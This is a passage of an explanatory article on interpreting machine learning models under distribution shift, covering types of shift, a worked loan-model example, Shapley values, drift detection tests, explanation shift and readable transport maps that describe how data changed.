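# Interpretability of Machine Learning Models under Distribution Shift

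## What can change in the data, and what there is to explain

A machine learning model learns a rule from one dataset and then applies it to another, which may come from a later year, another hospital or a different group of people. Distribution shift occurs when the two datasets follow different distributions. Interpretability is the study of how people can understand what a model does. Under distribution shift, the task is to explain what changed in the data and how the change affected the model's predictions and errors, and to determine whether explanations made before the shift still hold.

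Hundreds of US hospitals use a model from the software company Epic to flag patients at risk of sepsis. An outside evaluation found that it performed "substantially worse" than the vendor claimed, as Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky recount in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). That finding alone does not show what to repair. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where investigators notice that the inputs look different. Reweighting the data, a standard correction, barely helps because the second hospital uses different monitors, which produce different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

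### How two distributions can differ

Let X stand for the inputs to a model (also called features or covariates) and Y for the label it predicts. A distribution gives the frequency of every combination of the two. The model is trained on data from the source distribution, P, and then applied to data from the target distribution, Q. Distribution shift is any difference between P(X, Y) and Q(X, Y), the definition that Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues proposed in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012).

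Probability theory allows two ways of splitting such a joint distribution:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

Here P(X) is how common each kind of input is, and P(Y | X) is how likely each label is for a given input. The other split uses P(Y), how common each label is, and P(X | Y), how likely each kind of input is for a given label. In each split, either factor can change while the other stays fixed, which gives the four types that Butler and colleagues list.

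| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | A model that learned from younger patients meets older ones |
| Concept shift | $P(Y \mid X)$ | $P(X)$, in the pure case | New treatment protocols change the outcomes of similar patients |
| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | A disease is more common at another hospital but has the same symptoms |
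| Anti-causal feature shift | $P(X \mid Y)$ | $P(Y)$ | A different scanner renders the same disease differently |

In "concept shift", "concept" means what the model has to learn, not the human-readable features that interpretability researchers also call concepts.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected contradictory definitions of covariate shift, including one in which P(Y | X) changes. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines "individual selection bias" by the same condition that most people call covariate shift. Concept shift has a narrow and a wide sense. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term only if P(X) stays fixed, at least in problems where the inputs determine the label. Cai and colleagues use it for any change in P(Y | X), whether or not P(X) also changes. The wider sense is more useful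 for a real deployment.

The types of shift overlap when defined broadly. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If 10% of all patients are sick, someone with the symptom has a 47% chance of being sick. If 30% are sick, the chance is 77%. Only the disease rate changed, so this is label shift, but P(Y | X) changed too. Under label shift, the new label frequencies account for the whole change, which makes it much easier to correct than an arbitrary change in the relation between X and Y.

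Combined shifts, in which more than one factor changes, appear to be more common than early work assumed. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues set them aside because they considered them rarer than other shifts and impossible to solve. Butler and colleagues, however, call joint shifts more common than not in healthcare, and Cai and colleagues assume that real shifts mix both kinds of change. Which kind of change is most common also depends on the type of data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the inputs dominate in computer vision because people label different images consistently, while changes in P(Y | X) are common in tabular data because tables leave out variables that affect the outcome.

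### A lender's model

In an invented example, a lender uses a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. The first question is whether the applicant has a job. If so, the second is whether their income is high.

| Applicants | Tree's prediction | Share in source | Share in target | True repayment in source | True repayment in target |
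|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed, high income | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Employed, low income | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Unemployed | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

On the source data, the tree predicts the correct repayment rate for every group. Its mean prediction is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.53, and 53% of borrowers repay. On the target data, the mean prediction rises to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.58, while the actual repayment rate falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.46. The lender therefore loses more money on a pool of applicants that looks safer.

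The mix of applicants changed, and low-income employed applicants also became less likely to repay. Because the inputs changed too, this is not concept shift on the narrow definition. It is not label shift either. The overall repayment rate changed, but so did the mix of applicants among those who repay, with the share who are high-income and employed falling from 51% in the source to 39% in the target.

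The repayment rates are probabilities because two applicants with identical records can behave differently. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also uses probabilities instead of a fixed rule from input to label, because a fixed rule cannot account for noisy labels or unrecorded causes. Suppose low-income employed applicants repay at a rate of 0.7 if their rent is low and 0.3 if it is high, and the lender does not ask about rent. If three quarters of them pay low rent, the group repays at 0.6. If rents go up until only a quarter do, the group repays at 0.4, even though applicants with a given income and rent still repay at the same rate. The lender sees concept shift, but would have seen covariate shift if the data had included rent, so the type of a shift depends partly on what somebody chose to record. Butler and colleagues treat such changes, in hidden variables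 that influence both inputs and outcomes, as an important subtype of joint shift.

The lender can see the new mix of applicants on the day they apply, but can't see the fall in repayment until loans come due. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues that a better monitor cannot remove this delay. Any statistic computed without labels is a function of X, so if P(X) stays the same, the statistic's distribution does too, whatever happens to P(Y | X). If the mix of applicants in the loan example had not changed, every chart built from application forms would have stayed flat while repayment fell.

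Even with labels, P(Y | X) and Q(Y | X) can be compared only for inputs that occur in both distributions. Cai and colleagues build their method around this restriction. All three groups of applicants appear before and after the shift, so their repayment rates can be compared. If the target also contained self-employed applicants and the source had none, there would be no earlier repayment rate to compare with theirs.

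### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

The lender's tree is inherently interpretable, meaning that its own structure serves as the explanation. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, calls such models glass boxes and attributes their readability to having few parts and letting a person work out a prediction by hand. Both properties are matters of degree. A deep tree takes time to parse, and a linear model with hundreds of coefficients is unwieldy, so *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) limits its examples of readable models to shallow trees and simple linear models.

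A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate analysis of an existing model that nobody can read directly. One common kind is a surrogate, a readable model fitted to imitate the unreadable one. Another scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. For neural networks, sparse autoencoders can also rewrite internal activations as combinations of a few learned features.

The standard objection to post-hoc methods is that they can misdescribe the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race can match the model's predictions quite well while describing a calculation the model never performs. Distribution shift makes this worse because the surrogate matches the model only as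 long as the correlation holds, and it may not hold in a new population.

Such a surrogate lacks faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this measurement problem as open because the proxies rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

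Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, offer a definition that one can at least check. They require two things of an explanation that assigns scores to parts of a model or its input:

- Agreement: the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone alters those parts.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for the altered states, so the test does not push it into territory it has never met.

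Validity is the condition most relevant to shift, because it ties the quality of an explanation to the data the model learned from. Madsen and colleagues also extend the idea of inherent interpretability from small decision trees to their language model with 8 billion parameters. Its design splits each output score exactly into contributions from human-readable topics plus a leftover term. They present this as a guarantee for particular questions about the model and do not claim that a person can understand all of it.

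Researchers have long disagreed about whether readable models are less accurate. Rudin argues that they often lose no accuracy on structured data with meaningful features, and *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) takes the same view of tabular data but allows that images and text may differ. Changes in P(Y | X), the harder kind of shift, are also common in tabular data, so readable models are most competitive where that shift occurs.

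### Shapley values

Many of the methods for explaining predictions and shifts share one piece of mathematics. A Shapley value divides a total among the factors that produced it. The idea comes from game theory, where the factors are players and the total is what they earn together. Let N be a set of n factors and v(S) the result when only the factors in S are active. Factor i then receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

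The difference in the large brackets is what factor i adds once the factors in S are active. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly those factors come before i. The Shapley value of i is therefore its average contribution over all orders, and the values of all the factors add up to the total change, v(N) − v(∅). With two factors there are two orders, each with weight one half.

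SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies the formula to a single prediction, with the input features as factors. For example, the lender's tree predicts 0.6 for an employed applicant with a low income and 0.2 for a reference applicant with a high income but no job. The contributions of employment and income must add up to the difference of 0.4.

Switching employment first raises the prediction from 0.2 to 0.9, a change of 0.7. Switching it after income raises the prediction from 0.2 to 0.6, a change of 0.4. The Shapley value of employment is the average of these changes, 0.55. Switching income first does nothing, because the tree doesn't use income for unemployed applicants, and switching it second lowers the prediction from 0.9 to 0.6, so the Shapley value of income is −0.15. The two values add up to 0.4, the total change in the prediction, as Shapley values always do.

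The explanation depends heavily on the choice of reference. Employment would get the entire 0.4 and income nothing if the reference were an unemployed applicant with a low income. A reference may also be unrealistic. If the source data contained no unemployed applicants with high incomes, the tree's 0.2 for such a person is a guess, and the explanation depends on that guess. Madsen and colleagues criticize SHAP and similar methods for this problem. They argue that common reference values lie outside the training data, so the measured effect reflects how the model extrapolates.

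The factors in the formula don't have to be features. Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026), in *ShapShift*, use the formula to divide a change in a model's mean prediction among changes in the make-up of the data. The computation grows quickly with the number of factors, because each added factor doubles the number of subsets.

### Four questions about one shift

The lender could ask how the data changed. The unemployed share halved, the share of low-income workers doubled, and the low-income workers now repay less often. This is a shift explanation, which describes the applicants and borrowers and would be the same if the tree did not exist. What counts as a good shift explanation is partly a matter of choice. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls the problem inherently ill-defined and holds that no formal definition is possible. Kulinski and Inouye, in *Towards Explaining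 Distribution Shifts* (2022), choose one definition, a map that carries each source point to a target point.

Explaining why the predictions changed requires looking at both the data and the tree. The mean prediction rose by 0.05, and since the tree stayed the same, only a change in the mix of applicants can explain the increase. Repayment doesn't affect the mean prediction, which would still be 0.58 if every borrower in the target had defaulted.

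The lender needs repayment data to explain why the errors changed. The tree's mean prediction used to match the true repayment rate and now exceeds it by 0.12. The whole gap comes from low-income workers, who make up 0.6 of the applicants and whose repayment rate the tree overestimates by 0.2.

The size of a shift is a poor guide to how much it raises a model's error rate. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) prove this with a short formula in *When to Trust a PFN*. Let r be the ratio of a case's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source, and let ℓ be 1 where the model errs and 0 elsewhere. If every case in the target can also occur in the source, the rise in the error rate is the source average of (r − 1)ℓ. Only the cases that the model gets wrong contribute, so the change in the error rate depends on how much more or less common the shift makes those cases.

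The loan example shows that a shift can raise or lower the error rate. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a prediction above 0.5, and for the moment keep each group's repayment rate at its source value. The lender's decisions are then wrong for 10% of high-income workers, 40% of low-income workers and 20% of the unemployed. The overall error rate is 23% with the source mix and 30% with the target mix. A different shift, which turns all the low-income workers into high-income ones and leaves the unemployed alone, would lower the error rate to 14%. Both shifts have size 0.3 by the usual measure, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the groups' shares.

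Credit-risk validators already try to separate these causes. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) starts from a fall in a scorecard's ability to tell good borrowers from bad. It tests whether a change in composition explains the fall, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the remainder to degradation of the model. The remainder also includes any errors from the earlier steps, so it is weaker evidence of concept shift than the label suggests. Separating the causes is still worth attempting because they need different repairs. If a change in the mix of inputs caused the fall, reweighting or another form of domain adaptation (adjusting a model to the target distribution, usually with few or no target labels) may be enough. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, Cai and colleagues advise collecting new labels or finding additional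 features, such as rent.

An explanation of one prediction helps with none of this. If the low-income worker from the SHAP calculation applies again after the shift, the tree, the applicant's answers and the reference are all unchanged, so employment again gets 0.55 and income −0.15. Those numbers would be the same for every possible Q, so we cannot learn from them that the mix of applicants changed, why the mean prediction rose, or that the tree now overstates repayment for this kind of applicant.

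Replacing the reference applicant with the average applicant helps only a little. The values then add up to the gap between this prediction and the mean prediction, which is 0.07 in the source and 0.02 in the target. The smaller gap suggests that the mix of applicants has changed, but many different changes would produce the same 0.02, and the fall in repayment does not affect it. Pooling the explanations of many applicants recovers more, since the mix of explanations shifts with the mix of people. *Explanation Shift* (2023) proposes monitoring a model this way, but states that the method cannot detect concept shift without labelled target data.

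The Shapley values above, which explain a single prediction, remain faithful to the tree after the shift because it still computes what it computed before. But they are now a much weaker reason for granting the loan. Rudin points out that an explanation in this sense describes how a model works, not how the world works. A readable model keeps the lender from misreading the tree, but the tree can still be out of date.

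Post-hoc explanations can even stop being faithful to the model under shift, and testing for this takes care. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) studies explanations of single predictions on fraud data under covariate shift. The study first needed evidence that the relation between features and fraud had stayed stable. A classifier trained on the early period showed no significant drop in performance in later periods, although steady performance alone does not rule out concept shift.

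There is also some direct evidence on whether such explanations can reveal problems before the data shift. In *Distribution Shift Through the Lens of Explanations*, Steinhardt reports building image models with deliberate defects, such as a reliance on misleading cues, that affect performance after such a shift. Steinhardt then tested whether explanations such as Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions behind a prediction, could be used to distinguish the defective models from sound ones, but detection rates were typically low.

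## Detecting a shift and finding which features carry it

The lender first needs to know whether the new applicants differ from the old ones by more than chance would explain. A two-sample test computes a statistic that measures the difference between two samples, then gives a p-value, the probability of a statistic at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as a detected shift.

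Suppose 200 people apply after the shift. At the source shares, the lender would expect 60 high-income workers, 60 low-income workers and 80 unemployed applicants. The actual numbers are 40, 120 and 40. The chi-squared test for counts squares each gap, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(40-60)^2}{60} + \frac{(120-60)^2}{60} + \frac{(40-80)^2}{80} = 86.7$$

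With three groups and a fixed total, only two counts can vary freely, so the statistic has two degrees of freedom. By chance alone, it would exceed 5.99 in 5% of samples and reach 86.7 in fewer than one in a billion billion.

A small shift can produce a small p-value when the sample is large. If the share of high-income workers had risen by one percentage point and the unemployed share had fallen by one, the test statistic would be 0.1 with 200 applicants but 11.7 with 20,000. A large lender that relied on p-values alone would get alarms for changes that hardly matter.

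### Testing one feature at a time

For a numeric feature such as income, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. It compares the shares of old and new applicants who earn less than each income level, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares.

Running many such tests produces false alarms. With 20 independent features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so here a feature is flagged only if its p-value is below 0.0025.

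In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared this simple approach with more elaborate ones. They altered two standard image datasets by adding noise, rotating images or removing some or all of one class, among other changes, and counted how often each method detected the shift. With 1,000 images from the altered datasets, KS tests on every pixel detected 54% of the shifts and a joint test on all pixels detected 55%. They had expected the correction for multiple testing to lower the single-feature tests' detection rate more than that.

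Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reproduced those results closely and then tried the methods on 137.5 million rows from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol. They injected changes at known points to tell true alarms from false ones. The single-feature KS tests raised an alarm in every window of data, including those before the change.

Two columns of identifiers, one with 5.9 million distinct values, caused the problem. The reference sample and the later samples came from different parts of the tables, and their identifiers differed by a KS gap of about 0.20, while the injected change produced a gap of only 0.06. A Bonferroni correction does not help here because it guards against chance differences, and this difference was real but irrelevant. Pullu and colleagues suggest removing such columns or drawing both samples in the same way, but they have not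 yet tested which would have solved the problem.

### Testing all features together

Single-feature tests also miss changes in how features combine. Suppose half of all applicants are employed and half have high incomes, both before and after a shift. Before the shift, each of the four combinations makes up 25% of applicants. Afterwards, 40% are employed with a high income, 40% are unemployed with a low income, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. Testing employment and income separately can't detect this shift, because each feature is still split evenly.

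A joint test compares whole records. The best-known one, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), starts from a function k, the kernel, that scores how similar two records are. With x and x′ drawn from the source and z and z′ from the target,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z,z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,z)$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each dataset, and the last subtracts twice the average similarity between them. In the original loan example, let k be 1 for two applicants from the same group and 0 otherwise. The result is 0.34 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.14, and it would be 0 if the groups' shares had not changed. To get a p-value, a permutation test shuffles the source and target tags many times, recomputes the statistic each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the original value.

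Exact MMD compares every pair of rows, which is impractical for millions of rows. Pullu and colleagues used an approximation that took under three seconds per window of about 2.75 million rows, and set its alarm threshold using data from before the change. When the injected change altered between 5% and 10% of the labels in a scenario, the test raised an alarm in 80.4% of the affected windows and 3.2% of the unaffected ones. When it altered less than 0.6% of the labels, the test detected nothing. All the tests also spiked in one window before the change, which Pullu and colleagues attribute to ordinary daytime traffic patterns.

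No joint test is best for every kind of shift. Stolte, Rahnenführer and Bommert (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Numeric Datasets*, compared 36 methods on simulated data with 2 to 50 variables. They note that most earlier comparisons came from researchers proposing their own methods. They recommend combining four to six methods. In 90% to 95% of the two-dataset scenarios, at least one method in the combination came close to the best result. Combining methods is sensible when the form of the next shift is unknown, but it brings back the problem of multiple testing.

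### Domain classifiers

A domain classifier detects shift by predicting which dataset each record came from. The analyst labels source records 0 and target records 1, trains a classifier on half of them to predict the label, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the distributions are the same and both datasets contribute equally, no classifier has an expected accuracy above 50%.

The best possible rule in the loan example is to call low-income workers new and everyone else old. It is right for 60% of new applicants and 70% of old ones, so its accuracy on balanced data is 65%. In general,

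$$\text{best accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the measure by which the loan shift has size 0.3. Accuracy therefore measures the size of a shift as well as its presence. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses held-out accuracy in this way and obtains the p-value by permuting the tags. A real classifier may fall short of the best rule, so its expected accuracy gives only a lower bound on the size of the shift.

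Detecting a shift with a domain classifier takes a fair amount of data, since part of it goes to training. A classifier that gets 13 of 20 held-out records right has 65% accuracy, but random guessing would do at least as well 13% of the time. With 130 of 200 right, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. In the experiments of Rabanser and colleagues, the domain classifier detected 21% of shifts from 100 target images, 51% from 1,000 and 67% from 10,000. Newer tests try to avoid this loss of data to training, and *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) compares tests that set data aside for training with tests that use every record for the comparison.

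The choice of classifier also matters. In the example where only the combinations changed, the best rule again reaches 65% by classifying an applicant as new if job and income match. A logistic regression that adds separate scores for job and income would learn nothing, because neither feature's average changed. A decision tree of depth two can express the rule.

A detected shift may not harm a model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the original training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, although most researchers had treated the split as random. Many of the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigned to the test set were sixes. The training sixes leaned slightly to the right, while the test sixes were more open and centered. A KS test confirmed the difference, but it did not meaningfully affect the digit classifier's accuracy.

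### Finding which features moved

The lender can locate the shift by testing each question in the tree separately. Among the 200 new applicants, 160 have jobs, compared with an expected 120, which gives a chi-squared of 33.3. Among those 160 workers, 40 have high incomes, compared with an expected 80, which gives a chi-squared of 40.0. Both values far exceed 5.02, the Bonferroni threshold for two tests with one degree of freedom each. The shift therefore involves employment and, separately, the incomes of people with jobs.

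A common mistake is to flag a feature that changed only because another feature did. Suppose half of all workers have high incomes, no unemployed applicants do, and employment rises from 60% to 80%. The share of high earners among all applicants then rises from 30% to 40%, so a single-feature test flags income as well as employment. Income has not changed among workers or among unemployed applicants, so a test that conditions on employment flags only employment.

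*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses both kinds of test as baselines, including the KS test and a method by Kulinski and colleagues (2020) that tests whether a feature's distribution has changed given all the other features. Conditional tests are harder to run with many features because few records share the same values of the other features. They also can't always single out one feature. In the example where only the combinations changed, income given employment and employment given income both changed, and the data alone aren't enough to tell which feature shifted.

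Another approach is to train a domain classifier and check which features it uses. According to *Explanation Shift*, Barrabés and colleagues (2023) do this repeatedly with a tree-based classifier and then try to correct the shifted features. A single round can miss a shifted feature if two features carry the same information, since the classifier may use one and ignore the other.

Decision trees can also define the groups to compare. A 1999 method by Ganti and colleagues, which Stolte and colleagues include, fits a tree to each labelled dataset, overlays the two sets of leaves and compares the share of records in each resulting region. If both trees had the lender's three leaves, the output would be changes of −0.1, +0.3 and −0.2, which are easy to read. A later variant by Ntoutsi and colleagues (2008) scores the similarity of the inputs separately from the similarity of the labels within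 each region, which can help distinguish covariate shift from concept shift. Both methods use an inherently interpretable model to describe the shift, but they need labels from both periods.

### Explanation shift

A test on the inputs ignores the model, so it treats a change in an unused column like a change in a crucial one. One remedy is to test the model's outputs instead. This was the best approach overall in the comparison by Rabanser and colleagues, where KS tests on an image classifier's ten class probabilities detected 70% of shifts using 1,000 images. But changes in two features can cancel out in a prediction, and a change in the predictions does not show which features caused it.

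*Explanation Shift* tests the explanations of predictions, which keep each feature's contribution separate. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the model on source data.
2. Compute SHAP values for held-out source records and for new records. Each record becomes a list of contributions, one per feature.
3. Tag the source lists 0 and the new lists 1, and train a second classifier, the detector, to predict the tag.
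4. Measure the detector's AUC on held-out lists. The AUC is the probability that a random new list gets a higher score than a random source list, with ties counting half. A value near 0.5 means that the detector found no shift.
5. If the AUC is clearly higher, read the detector's coefficients to find the features whose contributions changed.

In the loan example, the reference is again an unemployed applicant with a high income. The contributions of employment and income are 0.7 and 0 for high-income workers, 0.55 and −0.15 for low-income workers, and both 0 for the unemployed. A logistic regression on these pairs reaches an AUC of 0.66, the highest possible with these three groups.

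Its coefficients are about 0.4 for employment's contribution and −7.7 for income's. Coefficients depend on the scale of the inputs, so the lender should multiply each by the range of its contribution, which gives magnitudes of 0.3 and 1.2. Income matters more, and its negative sign means that applicants whose income lowered their prediction are more likely to be new.

The next table compares three kinds of test on four shifts from the paper's analysis.

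| What changes | Tests on single inputs | Test on predictions | Test on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature the model ignores | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Two features swap ranges and their effects cancel out | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Two features become correlated | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Only the relation between inputs and label | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

The experiment on the ignored feature used 50,000 records with three features and a label that depended only on the first two. Adding 1 to every value of the third feature triggered the input test but didn't change the predictions or the SHAP values. The test correctly detected a change in the data, but an analyst would have been mistaken to take it as a warning about the model.

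When the correlation between the two features rose from 0 to 0.2, KS tests on the features gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while KS tests on their SHAP values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. In a related experiment, the researchers raised the correlation in steps and checked how closely each method's score followed it. Explanation shift had a correlation of 0.99 with the true change, against 0.97 for a distance between predictions and 0.18 for a domain classifier on the inputs. The 0.18 may overstate explanation shift's advantage, because the detector in this experiment was a logistic regression, and if the input classifier was one too, it could hardly have registered a change in correlation.

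The method had no such lead on real data. The researchers trained an income model on white Americans and then mixed in growing shares of another ethnic group. Explanation shift had a correlation of 0.98 with the new group's share, compared with 0.99 for KS tests on the inputs. But explanation shift adds information about which features affect a particular model. For income models trained on Californians in 2014 and applied to other places in 2018, the largest shift was in Puerto Rico, mainly because of place of birth. For a model of commuting time, the largest shift was in Kansas.

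Simple models showed less explanation shift than complex ones. When the researchers varied the depth of a decision tree, the arrival of a new group did not affect trees of depth one or two, and the detector's AUC rose as models became more complex. In a separate comparison of model types with a logistic regression as detector, the AUC was 0.551 for a single decision tree and 0.605 for gradient-boosted trees, which sum the outputs of many trees.

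A tree with one or two questions uses few features, so many changes in the data cannot affect its predictions, and its explanations take only a few distinct values. The experiment measured changes in explanations, not errors, so it does not establish that shallow trees are safe under shift. The lender's tree has depth two, yet its explanations shift clearly because the new applicants differ on the features it uses.

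### Why concept shift stays hidden without labels

Like other label-free statistics, SHAP values miss pure concept shift because they depend only on the inputs and the unchanged model. If repayment fell while the mix of applicants stayed the same, the SHAP values would have the same distribution before and after the shift, and the detector's expected AUC would be 0.5. A better detector or a different attribution method would not fix this.

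Pullu and colleagues also tested data streams in which only P(Y | X) changed, and their joint tests detected the change in every family of streams. This appears to contradict the argument, but those tests compared inputs and labels together, so they were not label-free in the sense used here. In the Trendyol data, they introduced the change through an artificial label and left the inputs untouched. The two labelling rules marked 22% and 45% of rows as positive, so a test could succeed by detecting only the increase in positives.

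Pullu and colleagues recommend including an outcome or the model's prediction in the tested data if either is available. Only the outcome can reveal pure concept shift, because a fixed model's predictions depend only on the features.

Explanations can help detect a shift once labels arrive. *Explanation Shift* gives an example in which the inputs stay the same but the label's formula changes from x₁²x₂ to x₁x₂², plus noise. It compares the SHAP values of the original model with those of a second model trained on the new labels. The labels and the predictions each have the same distribution as before, but the SHAP values differ because the two features have exchanged roles.

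### Whether the alarm comes before the failure

An alarm is most useful before the model starts to fail. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, studied this timing using a model that classifies graphs (networks of nodes joined by edges) and an explainer that scores how much each edge matters. They define failure using conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate, here 90%, as long as the data do not shift. The lead is the number of time steps from the alarm until the share of sets containing the true label starts to collapse.

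Explanations can change before predictions fail if the model can rely on more than one pattern. Suppose either of two patterns of edges is enough to recognize a graph, and drift erodes the first. The predictions stay correct because the second pattern remains, but importance moves from the first to the second. The predictions fail only when the second pattern erodes too.

The monitor tracks how much importance the kinds of edges that the model originally relied on have lost, and how importance is spread across kinds of edges. Szandala and Raczkowski group edges by how well connected their endpoints are, because nodes in a changing graph have no stable identity. Renumbering the nodes changed a naive statistic by 0.69 but left the grouped one unchanged.

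| Type of drift | Median lead, loss of importance only | Median lead, both statistics |
|---|---|---|
| First pattern thins out | 9 steps | 14.5 steps |
| Its edges reroute through new nodes | −14 steps | 8.5 steps |
| Its nodes disappear | 13 steps | 13 steps |
| Its nodes disappear while unrelated edges appear | 8 steps | 8 steps |
| Both patterns collapse at once | −1 step | 0 steps |

Each row summarizes 30 runs. The researchers added the second statistic after the first had failed on rerouted edges, so the 8.5-step lead is weaker evidence than the other leads. An early alarm depended on the model having a fallback for the first pattern. Of the 30 trained models, 18 still classified at least 96% of graphs correctly without that pattern, and their median lead was 20.5 steps when it thinned out. The other 12 had a median lead of −3.5 steps, so the alarm typically came too late.

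The conformal guarantee failed in all 30 runs when covariate shift increased the number of background edges. The loss-of-importance statistic raised no alarm in any of these runs, while the second statistic raised one in 29.

A simple MMD test on the number of edges per node, which does not use the model, gave earlier warning than the explanations. Its median lead across all the harmful drifts in the table was 8 steps, compared with 3 for the loss-of-importance statistic, with both thresholds set to give no false alarms on harmless changes. The explanations give a more specific alarm, which indicates a change in what the model relies on.

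The same trade-off appeared when the researchers injected a gradual drift into real Bitcoin transactions. The loss-of-importance statistic gave a median lead of 27 steps with no false alarms in 15 control runs, while the edge-count test gave a median lead of 32 steps with two false alarms. The only natural failure in the Bitcoin data followed the sudden shutdown of a darknet market, and none of the label-free statistics they tried warned of it. They had no natural example of gradual failure to test.

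## Describing a shift as a readable map from old data to new

The lender now knows that employment and income have shifted, but not which applicants differ, in which direction or by how much. In *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, Kulinski and Inouye describe the shift with a map T, a rule that changes each source record so that the changed records together look approximately like the target data. The rule explains the shift if a person can read it. Analysts already use a simple map when they report that average income rose by $2,000, which amounts to adding $2,000 to the income in every old record.

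### Choosing one map among many

Many different maps can produce the same target data. Suppose the source points are 0 and 10 and the target points are 2 and 20. One map sends 0 to 2 and 10 to 20. Another sends 0 to 20 and 10 to 2, and fits equally well. Optimal transport chooses the map that moves the points least:

$$T_{OT} = \arg\min_{T}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[c(x, T(x))] \quad \text{subject to} \quad T_{\#}P = Q$$

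Here c is the cost of a move, usually the squared distance, and T_#P is the distribution of T(x) when x comes from P. The average cost is (4 + 100)/2 = 52 for the first map and (400 + 64)/2 = 232 for the second, so optimal transport picks the first. The lowest possible average cost is the squared Wasserstein distance, W²(P, Q). Preferring small moves is an assumption about the shift, and the paper defends it as a form of Occam's razor.

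The optimal map may move each of several thousand records in its own way, which nobody could read. The paper therefore allows only maps from a readable set Ω. That set may not contain a map that fits exactly, so a penalty for misfit replaces the exact condition:

$$T_{IT} = \arg\min_{T \in \Omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[c(x, T(x))] + \lambda\, W^2(T_{\#}P,\, Q)$$

A larger λ gives a close fit more weight relative to small moves. Recomputing W² for every candidate map is slow, so the researchers solve the transport problem once and penalize the squared distance between T(x) and T_OT(x). This penalty can overstate the misfit but never understate it, because moving each T(x) to T_OT(x) is one way to reach the target, and W² is the smallest mean squared distance among all the ways to do so.

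The computation needed to solve the problem even once grows at least with the square of the number of records. This limits the method to thousands of records, far fewer than the millions in the Trendyol data.

### Moving few features or few groups

A k-sparse map changes at most k features. The algorithm picks the k features whose means differ most between the datasets. The mean version of the map then adds the difference in means to those features in every record. The transport version instead replaces each record's values for those features with those of its optimal-transport partner, so the change can vary between records.

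The shortcut of picking features by the change in their means can fail. If half of all incomes rise by $10,000 and the other half fall by $10,000, the mean stays the same and income ranks last. A proof in the paper's appendix shows that the transport version fits best when it uses the features with the largest squared movement, which would include income here.

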